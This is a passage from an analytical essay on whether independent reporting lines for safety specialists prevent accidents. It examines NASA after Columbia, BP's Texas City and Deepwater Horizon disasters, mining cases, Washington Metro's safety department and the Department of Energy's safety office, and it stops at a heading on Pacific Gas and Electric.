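Another explanation of the accident puts much less weight on the position of the safety offices. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit a booster. The next readiness review accepted an argument for continuing to fly that the chair of the Mission Management Team later called "lousy" in an e-mail. The programme was also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time. John Logsdon, a member of the Board, told PBS's *Columbia Report Background* that the shuttle's budget and workforce had each fallen by 40% during the 1990s.

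People who had grown used to foam strikes might have ignored them whoever the safety offices reported to. The headquarters safety office is the hardest case to explain by reporting lines, because its head reported to the Administrator and it still approved the flights. The shuttle also flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents while its safety offices depended on programme money. At most, this arrangement made an accident more likely, and it cannot explain why one happened on Columbia's last flight.

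The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted much of this. It listed resource constraints, schedule pressure and reliance on past success among the organisational causes. But it argued that such pressures are always present in a programme of this kind, and that they easily influenced safety decisions because the safety organisation depended on the programme for resources and could not analyse hazards itself. Habits could also last longer because no one outside the programme had the authority and means to challenge them. After the accident, the Board tested how well the shuttle's wing panels withstood foam strikes, and it argued that safety experts in a stronger organisation would have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

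This is a good answer to the claim that habit was a separate cause, since a test can correct a false belief if somebody is able to order it. It does not show that an independent office would have ordered the test. Safety experts with their own budget would still have had to pick foam out of thousands of known hazards when nearly everyone considered it minor. The Board observed that an organisation's culture can persist through reorganisations. It still chose structural change over grounding the shuttle or improving procedures within the existing structure, because it judged that better management practices alone would have limited effect.

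### The two recommendations and the Navy's example

The first of the Board's two recommendations about independence, 7.5-1, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. This body of engineers would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, run the systems for analysing hazards, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

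The power to grant waivers mattered because NASA relied on them heavily. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items in the most serious categories, whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these were flying under waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. At the time, the programme that wanted to launch also decided which requirements to waive.

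Recommendation 7.5-2 was to give the headquarters safety office direct line authority over the whole shuttle safety organisation, with independent resources. This repeated the part of the Rogers Commission's advice that NASA had not carried out. It would have let safety staff object without risking their budget, but the programme would have kept control of the requirements unless NASA also adopted 7.5-1, which gave that control to independent engineers. Adopting 7.5-1 alone would have left the staff who checked daily work dependent on the programme.

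Much of this design came from the US Navy. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they did. The Board compared SUBSAFE with the shuttle programme.

| Matter | SUBSAFE | Shuttle programme in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a safety requirement | The programme manager needs approval from the technical authority and from the organisation that verifies compliance | The programme controls both the requirements and the waivers |
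| Checking compliance | A separate central organisation | Readiness reviews in which the programme controls engineering and safety |
| Budget pressure | Relatively little | The programme manager weighs safety against cost and schedule |
| Learning from accidents | Extensive training based on lost submarines | No use of past accidents to train new engineers and future managers |

At Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of Navy ships from design to disposal, the technical authority is itself responsible for safety, rather than a separate safety office. The people who decide whether a reactor is safe therefore know it in detail and do not answer for the delivery date. This arrangement combines the main advantages of closeness to the work and independence, which a safety team inside a product unit or a legal department cannot easily do. The director of Naval Reactors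 serves for at least eight years. Its leaders ask for dissenting opinions and, when nobody dissents, expect management to supply the criticism.

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record cannot show how much of the success came from the reporting structure and how much from training, long tenure, money or the technology. The Board chose organisations known for their success and acknowledged that they differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. It did not look for organisations that had independent technical authorities but poor safety records, which would have been a harder test of its recommendation.

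The Board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies Air Force launches. The Board reported that 2.9% of unmanned rockets launched with this verification failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. It attributed the difference to the corporation's work, but the two groups probably also differed in their rockets, customers and budgets.

### What NASA did next

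The Board made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. NASA had to produce a detailed plan for the organisational changes before flight, but did not have to complete them. An independent Return to Flight Task Group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15, as BTW Media recounts. The other three were technical, covering foam loss, the strength of the orbiter and repairs in orbit, so the group's verdict is weak evidence about whether safety staff had become independent. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005 but shed a large piece of foam from another part of its tank, and NASA paused flights again.

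NASA first placed the new technical authority under its Chief Engineer, who issued warrants giving individual engineers the final word on the requirements for a particular system or discipline. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, soon replaced this scheme. He returned technical authority to the engineering organisations at the centres, under the centre directors, and kept it separate from programme managers. NASA's later rules for space flight programmes provide for three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. These authorities are funded separately from the programmes and can take a disagreement up their own reporting line as far as the Administrator.

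The revision brought authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, which a small group of warrant holders might have struggled to do. It also departed from the Board's design. A centre director has no launch date of his own to meet, but he wants programmes to bring work to his centre, so he has some reason to keep their managers content. Whether this weakens the authority depends on how often its holders refuse a waiver and what happens when they do, neither of which is shown on the organisation chart.

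Congress established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, to give NASA outside advice on safety. The panel can report to the Administrator and to Congress, but it cannot stop a launch, and despite its independence it has sometimes lacked relevant facts. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joints. In 1996 the panel concluded that the move to a single shuttle contractor had not created unacceptable risks, three years before the internal review team warned about the effects of cost-cutting.

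The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that open retaliation for raising a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA, and that its members had neither seen nor heard of any. They were more concerned about quieter discouragement, such as a dismissive answer, and about "organizational silence", when employees cannot or will not speak up. The panel learns about these problems largely by talking to managers, employees and contractors. This is a reasonable way to hear about reprisals but a poor way to count unspoken concerns, because someone who stays quiet with a manager may also stay quiet with the panel.

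NASA's staff fell sharply after that assessment. The panel's next report, published in February 2026, recorded people leaving NASA during 2025 at a rate "not seen in years". According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, and said that budget cuts had pushed the International Space Station to "the brink of safe operations". NASA's announcement of the report listed workforce, acquisition, technical authority and budgets among the connected causes of the agency's biggest challenges. Separate funding can stop a programme manager from cutting the staff who check the programme, but it protects those staff much less when the whole agency shrinks.

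The report also renewed the old complaint about contractors. NASA had bought new spacecraft as fixed-price services while they were still being developed, and the panel found that this confused responsibilities and limited NASA's technical oversight. One of these spacecraft was Boeing's Starliner, which lost five thrusters and, for a time, some control near the space station during its first crewed flight in 2024. NASA did not formally declare a mishap or a serious close call at the time. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation up to the agency's safety office. Panel member Charles Precourt said that without one, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions.

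NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025 and later classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reported that the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, presented the findings in February 2026 and said that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its assessment of Starliner's risks. Technical authority had by then been formally separate from programme management for about twenty years, but this had not prevented a programme's goal from affecting the risk assessment. The safety office's role in the investigation had also depended on a declaration that senior leaders did not make.

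## Safety specialists in oil, chemical and mining companies

Oil, chemical and mining companies run many sites, so a safety specialist at a refinery or mine can answer either to the site manager or to a senior specialist at head office. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University (ANU), argues that specialists should answer to head office. His evidence comes largely from accidents, including two at the oil company BP. Much of it concerns process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Process safety requires different knowledge from personal safety, the prevention of falls, cuts and similar injuries.

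### The reporting line at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated both the equipment and the organisation. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery's process safety group consisted of a manager and four coordinators. They oversaw the safety review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year, or 300 to 400 per person. They also led hazard analyses, coordinated audits and decided which events to investigate as process safety incidents.

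The group belonged to the department for health, safety, security and environment. According to an opinion piece by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, the process safety manager reported to the head of that department, the HSE manager, and had no direct line to the site leader. The process safety manager also had no line to BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment, whose office wrote standards but did not check whether sites met them. Brady writes that the HSE manager knew little about process safety and concentrated on personal injuries, the only safety measure in the HSE manager's incentive scheme.

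The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003–2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonuses.

In 2003 BP stopped counting the site's completed process safety tasks in the bonus formula. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to this change. Two yearly figures cannot rule out other causes, such as a staff shortage. But the CSB describes no change in the group's own reporting line in those years, so the fall suggests that managers' bonuses mattered independently of the reporting line.

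### Where the warnings went

A month before the explosion, the HSE manager wrote, "we are on the verge of something bigger happening", though Brady's account makes this manager sound indifferent to a disaster. The department predicted in its plan for 2005 that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. The process safety manager had briefed the plant's managers in August 2004 and the site leader in September, and many warnings reached people well above the site.

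| Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| In most start-ups over five years, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level instrument | Nobody, because operators did not report it | None |
| A 2002 study found a risk of a major accident and proposed $235 million more for maintenance | Executives in London | Refining leaders told sites to curb spending |
| The site scored poorly on process safety in 2004 | The site leader and a meeting of BP's refining leaders | In March 2005 the site added the completion of process safety tasks to its goals |
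| Three people died in 2004 | Refining executives, although a yearly report to the chief executive omitted the deaths | Site managers proposed programmes on following rules |
| A staff survey found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | The vice-president for refining, in February 2005 | Refining executives praised the site's safety efforts |

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said in a speech that audits and other warnings about process safety either never reached BP's executives and board or went unanswered, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Regulator* (2007). An independent reporting line is a more obvious remedy for warnings that never arrive than for warnings that go unanswered. BP's policy required site leaders to send a yearly safety report to the chief executive. In practice they sent it to the staff of the vice-president for refining, who combined it with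 reports from other refineries. Managers of the refining and marketing business then condensed the combined report again. This is the kind of filtering that Downs described, and a specialist with a separate reporting line could have bypassed it.

It is less clear that such a reporting line would have made executives respond. According to BP's HSE vice-president for refining, they considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. They were judging the danger of an explosion by a measure of much smaller accidents. A process safety specialist of equal rank could have pointed this out, which is probably the best support the Texas City evidence offers for Hopkins's position.

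### The merger and the budget cuts

Texas City had belonged to the American company Amoco, whose central process safety group reported to the senior vice-president in charge of its oil business. After BP and Amoco merged, BP dispersed this work, replaced the formal central organisation with voluntary groups and stopped updating Amoco's engineering specifications. In 2007 the Baker Panel, which independently reviewed BP's US refineries, concluded that BP's organisation produced "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, also cites the panel's finding that BP gave refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety.

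Amoco's safety group ranked high in the company but did not report independently, because its boss ran the oil business. It did not protect the Texas City refinery's budget either. From 1992 to 1999, mostly before the merger, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. The merged company then set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25%. From 1998 to 1999, the refinery's capital spending on safe operation and on meeting safety and environmental law fell by 45%. Dispersing the safety group cannot explain the whole decline, because support had been falling for much longer and the merger changed budgets as well as reporting lines.

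The leader of another BP refinery considered the 25% cut unsafe and refused to make the full cut. A line manager could therefore protect safety spending without help from a central function, but few people would want a refinery's safety to depend on having such a manager. Texas City's own leader opposed another proposed 25% cut in late 2004 and won back less than half of it.

The refinery's procedure for reviewing changes covered staffing and organisation, but managers generally did not apply it to restructurings or budget cuts. The consultants who ran the staff survey said they had never seen so many reorganisations and changes of leader in so short a time. Safety initiatives ended when the leaders who had started them left.

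### Deepwater Horizon and BP's new function

In April 2010 BP lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 men and cost BP more than $60 billion. Hopkins (2022), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety*, attributes the blowout partly to undisciplined engineering decisions by people who answered to local business managers. Monteiro and colleagues explain that this could weaken a decision because the manager who weighed an engineer's safer method against cost and production was also the engineer's boss. The manager could reject the proposal without a senior engineer assessing it.

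Shortly before the accident, BP had begun to change these reporting lines by separating engineering from operations in its Gulf of Mexico drilling. Three days before the blowout, the manager of the well's operations complained in an email that he no longer knew what he was allowed to do since the separation. The engineers still belonged to the local business, so they did not have the independent reporting line that Hopkins recommends. Because the change was so recent, it is also difficult to say how much the old arrangement contributed to the accident and how much confusion over the new one did.

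After the accident, BP placed its engineers under head office and created a Safety and Operational Risk function, whose director reported to the chief executive. Several hundred of the function's staff worked inside the business units and sat on their management committees, but they reported to superiors in the function, who decided their rewards and promotion. BP gave these staff "defined intervention rights" over technical and operational work.

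In 2022 Hopkins wrote that BP still used this model, had suffered no major accident since adopting it and credited the structure for this. He told Kerin (2024), in *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, that the redesign "led to a significant improvement in process safety". He gave no figures in either place, and did not say how often the specialists had used their right to intervene or whether BP's reorganisation of its senior leadership in 2020 had affected their director's standing. His accounts therefore show that the function survived, but not that it kept its original rank and powers. He also told Kerin that companies tend to return to their old ways once memories of a major accident fade and people move on.

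BP's accident record supports his claim less than it may appear to. The company had serious accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, at Texas City in 2005 and in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, about one every five years. If accidents happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 12 years would be about 9%. At one every ten years, it would be about 30%. The lower rate may be closer to BP's underlying risk, because BP reorganised after an unusually bad run and could have expected fewer accidents afterwards even without the new function.

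The answer also depends on what counts as a major accident. In September 2022, the month of Hopkins's submission, a fire killed two workers at a refinery that BP operated near Toledo, Ohio. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) quotes the agency's report on the Toledo refinery, which recommended that everyone in the chemical industry know about the Texas City explosion.

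### What Hopkins proposes

Hopkins wants companies to organise their "voices for safety" into separate functions. A chief engineer or chief process safety risk officer would lead each function and answer directly to the chief executive. The staff would take an active part in the business units, but senior specialists would judge their performance. None of them would be eligible for a bonus based on production, profit or cost reduction.

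Under this design, companies would still sometimes choose production over extra safety. Hopkins wants the chief executive to decide serious disputes after hearing from people of equal rank on both sides. When one site manager is responsible for both safety and profit, that manager settles the conflict before anyone senior knows about it. Hopkins would also give the head of the safety function direct access to the board, which would appoint that person or confirm the appointment.

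His most detailed example is the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, Australia, where an explosion in 2020 seriously injured five men. The mine's owner, Anglo American, had a technical director who was responsible for catastrophic risks and sat on its top management committee. The director's staff in London wrote a standard on preventing gas explosions but did not enforce it. Technical experts in Brisbane answered to the head of the Australian business, and the mine's ventilation officer answered to the mine's managers. The specialists at the mine had at most a secondary reporting line to those in Brisbane. Safety specialists therefore had little authority at the mine, despite having a senior director at head office.

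Before the explosion, the head of technical services in Brisbane recommended drilling three horizontal holes to drain methane from a seam above the coal that the mine planned to extract. The mine's general manager agreed, but a later risk assessment at the mine reduced the number to two. Under time pressure, the mine abandoned one hole partway through and never started the other. Five people served as ventilation officer in the 19 months before the explosion. Hopkins's inquiries suggested that they resigned because they lacked the resources and influence to do the job.

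Hopkins infers that managers overrode the expert to keep production on schedule, and that an independent reporting line would have hindered decisions like this. That seems plausible, but the expert would still have needed to learn that drilling had stopped and to persuade someone in London that it mattered. Hopkins also acknowledges that he reconstructed the company's structure from incomplete information. He was trying to persuade Queensland's parliament to require such functions by law.

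Hopkins makes a similar argument about the Brazilian mining company Vale, whose dam at Brumadinho failed in January 2019. Vale had one group of specialists who managed its dams day to day and a higher-level group responsible for the dams' risks. The higher-level group could have served as a second line in the three lines model, but both groups answered to the management of the iron ore business. An independent investigation concluded that a second line outside that business could have reduced the shortcomings behind the disaster.

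Hopkins opposes production bonuses for safety specialists but supports some safety bonuses. He recommends rewarding coal mines for reducing the number of times methane exceeds its limit, because instruments record these events automatically. This would give managers a usable measure of hazard reduction to set against their production targets. He opposes bonuses for reducing serious incidents in general, because people could earn them by reporting fewer incidents or reclassifying them.

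### A company with dotted lines

Monteiro and colleagues studied an unnamed oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017 by observing meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Its head of health, safety and environment answered to the director of corporate services and had a dotted line to the chief executive. Safety managers in the production units answered to local managers and had a dotted line to head office. Some units took advantage of this by asking an expert in another department when they disliked a head-office expert's advice. The company was able to centralise a function if it chose to, because in a similar reorganisation of human resources it made the units' personnel managers answer to head office.

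In one of the study's examples, two production facilities each lost the backup pump in a safety system. Staff at one facility assessed the added risk and paid for an expensive temporary replacement. Staff at the other decided that the loss did not count as a change, so they did no risk analysis and kept operating for almost two months without extra precautions. The regulator then shut the facility down until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

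Monteiro and colleagues attribute this difference to decentralisation, because no head-office specialist had to review either decision. But both facilities belonged to the same decentralised company, so its structure can explain why nobody at head office corrected the careless decision, not why the other facility made a careful one. The researchers accept that decentralised companies can operate safely, and argue only that a poor decision is more likely to go uncorrected at some point.

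In another example, head-office engineers had tightened a standard to require gas separation and flaring for a type of work on oil wells. Instead of obtaining more equipment, one local business assessed the risk of working without the flare. Local managers could approve such exceptions themselves, much as the shuttle programme controlled its own waivers. An accident followed that severely injured two operators. A specialist with authority over exceptions could have made a direct difference here, since the experts who wrote the standard had no say in whether the business could depart from it.

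### Balu's test

Balu's ANU thesis, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, examined Hopkins's claim by asking 30 specialists at nine companies in the Australian resources sector about their opinions and experiences at work. Balu wrote a case study of each company and compared the specialists' formal positions with the influence they believed they had on operational and strategic decisions.

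The specialists typically could not meet their responsibilities within their official roles, so they challenged the limits of those roles or found ways around them. In the thesis, Balu concluded that organisational design affects whether safety-critical technical details travel reliably, as Hopkins argues, but also identified three other factors that can strengthen or weaken a specialist's influence: support from leaders, management systems and personal credibility. Companies widely expected specialists to be persuasive. Balu reads this as a sign that people accept that specialists have little formal authority and are unlikely to get more.

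These findings support a modest version of Hopkins's argument, in which reporting lines matter alongside other factors. The study averaged just over three people per company, too few to show how much each factor contributes. Structure and leadership are especially hard to separate because the chief executive shapes both. The thesis also measures perceived influence, and specialists may not know which decisions their advice changed. Line managers' accounts of the same decisions would be a useful check.

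When Safety Solutions asked Hopkins what people could do without support at the top, he answered, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere." On this view, management support is partly a condition for a successful reorganisation and not only a result of it.

### Site knowledge and responsibility

One objection to central functions is that people at head office know less about a site and take longer to decide. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that passing decisions upwards can overload senior managers and slow their response. Hopkins would keep specialists at the site and send only unresolved disputes up the reporting line. This preserves much of their local knowledge, but the disputes could still overload senior managers. If 300 specialists each took one dispute a year to the chief executive, she would have more than one to settle every working day. Most disputes must therefore be settled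 at lower levels, where the outcome will depend on how credible the threat of escalation is.

A central function may also take responsibility away from line managers and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, give them less reason to look for hazards. The company that Monteiro and colleagues studied tried to avoid this by holding business managers accountable for identifying hazards and managing risks, with head-office experts as advisers. But clear responsibility does not guarantee expertise or attention. Process safety at Texas City got worse even though the site's leader was responsible for safety.

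A company can keep line managers responsible and also require a specialist's consent to dangerous changes. The manager might then treat that consent as proof that the change is safe, and the specialist might assume that the manager has checked the details. Hopkins's cases do not measure how often this happens. A company could investigate it by counting the hazards that operating staff report before and after it creates the specialist function.

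### What accidents leave out

Most of the evidence for Hopkins's argument comes from companies that had accidents. Accident investigators rarely examine similarly organised companies that had none, so they cannot tell whether the structure they criticise is unusual. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* describes research that found similar organisational and cultural precursors in the Columbia accident, the Texas City explosion and the collapse of a pedestrian walkway at the Port of Ramsgate in England. These shared features may have contributed to the accidents or may simply be present in most large organisations.

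These invented figures show how little we can learn from a collection of accident reports. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have safety specialists who report to local managers, and the other 20 have an independent reporting line. The table compares two possibilities over ten years. In both, companies with an independent line have a 5% accident risk.

| Reporting line | Companies | Accidents if local lines make no difference | Accidents if local lines double the risk |
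|---|---|---|---|
| Local managers | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| Independent line | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of accidents at companies with local lines | – | 80% | 89% |

Either way, most of the accident reports would involve local reporting lines. With so few accidents, a reader would find it almost impossible to tell 80% from 89%. To see the difference in risk, the reader also needs to know how many companies of each kind had no accident.

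BP's refineries allow a rough comparison because they all belonged to the same decentralised company. As of August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of that year's process safety losses at these refineries, and for 45% over five years. The company's overall structure can't fully explain this difference, and worn-out equipment after years of cuts probably explains part of it. Hopkins could reply that the structure allowed BP to leave one refinery in that condition. Testing this would require data from companies with central functions, including how they treated their oldest plants.

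Hindsight also biases the evidence, because investigators know which warnings came true. In 2001, managers at the Texas City refinery said that a worker would die within three to four years without significant improvement. Safety staff at refineries that never exploded may have made equally alarming predictions, but nobody has had much reason to collect them.

The sources are also not fully independent of one another. Hopkins advised the CSB on its Texas City investigation, and the CSB's report cites his work. He co-wrote the study with Monteiro, Brady draws on him, and Balu's thesis comes from the university where Hopkins is an emeritus professor. Their evidence may still be right, but agreement among them should not count as several separate confirmations.

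Accident reports are much better at showing how a particular warning got lost than whether a reporting line changes the risk, since investigators can read emails and question witnesses. To measure the effect on risk, researchers would need to select companies by reporting structure and compare their results. They could count events that happen more often than explosions, such as leaks or high methane readings. At Texas City, releases of hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, which is enough to reveal a trend before a disaster. But independent specialists may report leaks that local managers would have ignored, so a company could appear to become more dangerous just after its reporting improved. Automatic measurements would reduce this problem.

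## Safety offices that were moved: transit, nuclear, gas and aircraft

Accident investigators work back from a disaster to the reporting lines, but a reviewer can also start with a reorganisation and compare the support the safety function had before and after it. Federal reviewers did this at Washington's Metro and at the US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear sites. The gas and electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the aircraft maker Boeing changed their reporting lines after fatal accidents, and outsiders assessed both. None of the reviewers had a similar organisation that hadn't moved its safety office to use as a comparison, so they could establish when support changed better than why it changed.

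### Six reorganisations at Washington's Metro

On 22 June 2009 a Metro train hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), attributed the crash to a control system that had failed to detect the stationary train. It also criticised how Metro managed safety, including the chief safety officer's lack of resources and authority.

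In 1997, after a fatal accident near Shady Grove station, the NTSB called for a strong, independent safety department under Metro's general manager, as a check on the small group of executives who made the main decisions. The Federal Transit Administration's *State Safety Oversight Program* (2010), an audit that began with a visit in December 2009, reports that Metro had reorganised the department six times since 2005, although the audit's summary counts three reorganisations in four years. The department had gained and lost its direct line to the general manager several times, and four people had run it since 2007.

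The change that the audit describes in most detail came in 2007, when Metro took quality assurance out of the safety department. The department lost access to employees who knew engineering, auditing and systems analysis, and Metro had not replaced their expertise by the time of the audit. That loss clearly came with the move, but the cause of the department's vacancies is less clear. Ten of its 41 posts were empty, including all four for the analysts who should have studied hazards across the whole system. Metro's managers blamed budget cuts and the difficulty of hiring engineers, which could have left the same posts empty no matter where the department reported.

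By December 2009 the chief safety officer again reported directly to the general manager. But the auditors saw no document showing that anyone had briefed the general manager on the main hazards, and Metro could not produce a list of its ten greatest safety concerns. Safety staff did not receive the monthly reports of the operations, maintenance and quality departments. The manager in charge of rail operations said the reports were on the internal website, but the safety staff did not know where. Earlier that year the safety staff had learned from *The Washington Post* that train doors were opening improperly.

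The department therefore had rank but lacked the information it needed. However, Metro was still looking for a permanent safety chief, and the head of its transit police was filling in, so this was a poor test of what a permanent chief could have done in the same position.

The safety department also had little part in decisions. After trains killed two track workers in 2006, Metro rewrote its rules for protecting them, but it could not show the auditors any analysis of how the new rules would affect safety. When more track workers died in 2009, it began another revision, again without asking the safety department for an analysis. The track department drew up its plans for the 2011 budget without a review by safety staff, although the plans mentioned almost 2,000 pieces of test equipment overdue for calibration.

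Metro began closing safety problems faster without any change in the reporting line. The Tri-State Oversight Committee, an outside body, kept a list of problems that Metro had promised to correct, and the two organisations had aimed to close five a month. After the deadly collision, senior operations and maintenance executives started attending the meetings about this list, and the number of open items fell from 140 in October 2009 to 66 in December. Some of the speed may reflect haste, because the crash had just put everyone under scrutiny and the committee verified the closures from documents. But Metro and the committee both credited the executives' presence, which fits Ocasio's argument that decisions depend on who attends to a problem and in what setting.

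Metro then hired a permanent chief safety officer who reported to the general manager, and its board set up a safety committee in September 2010. Metro's operator, WMATA, reports that it increased its full-time safety staff from eight in 1997 to 61, nearly double the 2010 number. Deborah Hersman of the NTSB testified that Metro's response to the investigation was a significant step forward.

In January 2015 an electrical fault filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke. According to ISHN's *NTSB makes urgent call for direct federal safety oversight of WMATA* (2015), the NTSB found little improvement in the oversight of Metro's safety since the Fort Totten collision. The NTSB called for a stronger outside regulator, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the larger internal department was doing its job.

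### The Department of Energy's merged office

The Department of Energy regulates the safety of its own nuclear facilities. Contractors run the facilities, and the department's program offices supervise the contractors and are also responsible for research, weapons work and clean-up. In October 2006 the department merged its Office of Environment, Safety and Health with an office that assessed safety and security performance to form the Office of Health, Safety and Security. The new office was the department's only safety office independent of the program offices.

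In the merger, the department put a career official in charge of the new office instead of a political appointee confirmed by the Senate. It also moved more than 20 posts for nuclear safety experts, who had helped to review facilities, from the old safety office to the program offices. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, neither supported nor opposed the merger. In a letter to the Secretary of Energy, it called the reorganisation a distraction from a shortage of qualified safety staff and a lack of support for those the department had.

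The congressional auditor that had warned NASA in 1990, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), judged the new office against five criteria. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that the office fell short on all five. Several of its findings concern the "safety basis", a technical analysis of whether a facility can operate safely.

| Criterion | What GAO found | When or why the shortfall arose |
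|---|---|---|
| Independence from the program offices | No part in approving the safety basis of new facilities, no staff based at sites, and a head who ranked below the program heads | The department withdrew its site staff in 1999 and had ended routine safety-basis reviews in 1993. The change of head came in 2006 |
| Technical expertise | More than 20 expert posts gone, and four vacancies for nuclear safety specialists | The posts moved in 2006. Competition for specialists made the vacancies hard to fill |
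| Ability to review sites and have problems corrected | No inspection in five years at 8 of 22 sites, and no knowledge that 31 of 205 facilities lacked an up-to-date safety basis | The department gave the program offices the main responsibility |
| Enforcement | Nine of the 25 commonest violations were at least as frequent in 2007 as in 2005 | The department treated prevention as mainly the program offices' task |
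| Public access to reports | Inspection reports closed to the public | The department restricted access after the attacks of September 2001 |

Much of the authority the old office lost was gone before the 1993 merger. In 1985 the Secretary of Energy gave the office the power to shut down a dangerous nuclear facility and a say in approving new ones. A separate nuclear safety office later took over the reviews of defence facilities. When the department merged that office into the old one in 1993, it transferred the staff without the duty to review. NASA's Crew Safety Panel similarly lost its functions in a merger.

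The old office began placing its own representatives at sites in 1988 and had 32 by 1994. The official in charge at the time said that within months they documented problems that helped him persuade the Secretary to close some production facilities temporarily. By 1999 program offices were complaining about the representatives' uneven qualifications, and contractors were complaining about conflicting instructions. The department abolished the posts and decided that the safety office should inspect sites more often instead. But GAO's yearly counts add up to 29 inspections from 1995 to 1999 and 25 from 2000 to 2004. The department was cleaning up some sites in those years, so it may have needed fewer inspections.

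Enforcement had also been weak before 2006. A contractor at the Hanford site in Washington State was fined $316,250 in 2005 and spilled about 85 gallons of highly radioactive material there in 2007. The new office investigated the spill and identified five problems essentially the same as those behind the earlier fine. Across the department, contractors reported 235 nuclear safety violations in 2006 and 164 in 2007, the new office's first full year. The drop could reflect safer work, but the office's own officials thought some contractors had become hesitant to report violations.

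### The department's reply

Jeffrey Kupfer, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, called GAO's draft report "fundamentally flawed". He objected mainly that GAO had judged one office in isolation, when the department held the program offices responsible for safety and used the independent office to check them. The program offices had more than 180 representatives at sites, over five times as many as the old safety office ever had. The department argued that people who walked through a facility regularly could review its safety basis better than headquarters staff, because each facility was different. It added that an office could not independently inspect a safety basis it had approved.

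GAO answered that the site representatives also had to help program offices meet their goals at reasonable cost, so they could not replace an office whose only mission was safety. Both arguments have some merit. The 20 experts still worked for the department after 2006, and their transfer helped the program offices build central safety groups, which an outside nuclear safety board had called for in 2004. The department as a whole may have lost little expertise, although its independent office lost a lot.

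Neither side measured whether the program offices' reviews were better or worse than independent ones. The most relevant evidence in GAO's report comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors and had examined the department's oversight of a waste treatment plant at Hanford. The commission found that staff who acted as both owner and regulator spent less effective time on nuclear safety than its own staff would have spent on a similar plant. It still considered the department's system adequate if implemented properly.

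GAO and the department also disagreed about rank. The department said a career official would retain knowledge when administrations changed and have less reason to make the current one look good. It added that the new head had excellent access to the Secretary. GAO replied that the next head might not, because that access depended on the current Secretary's choices rather than on law.

GAO softened its two most contested recommendations before publication. It dropped its demand that the independent office approve each safety basis, and it asked for a greater presence at sites instead of a permanent one. GAO later recorded all five of its recommendations as implemented. In 2009 the office had put its inspection reports online, improved its database of facilities and given new facilities higher priority for inspection, but it had not put resident staff back at the sites. Someone who read only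 "implemented" would probably overestimate how much authority the office had regained.

The department split the office again in May 2014. Safety policy went to an office under an Under Secretary, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of the Associate Under Secretary for Environment, Health, Safety and Security*. Inspection and enforcement went to an office that reports directly to the Office of the Secretary, according to the department's *About the Office of Enterprise Assessments*. This gave the inspectors a separate reporting line from the people who write the rules. A later Federal Register notice also moved the head of safety policy up, from reporting to an Under Secretary to reporting to the Deputy Secretary.

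### Pacific Gas and Electric

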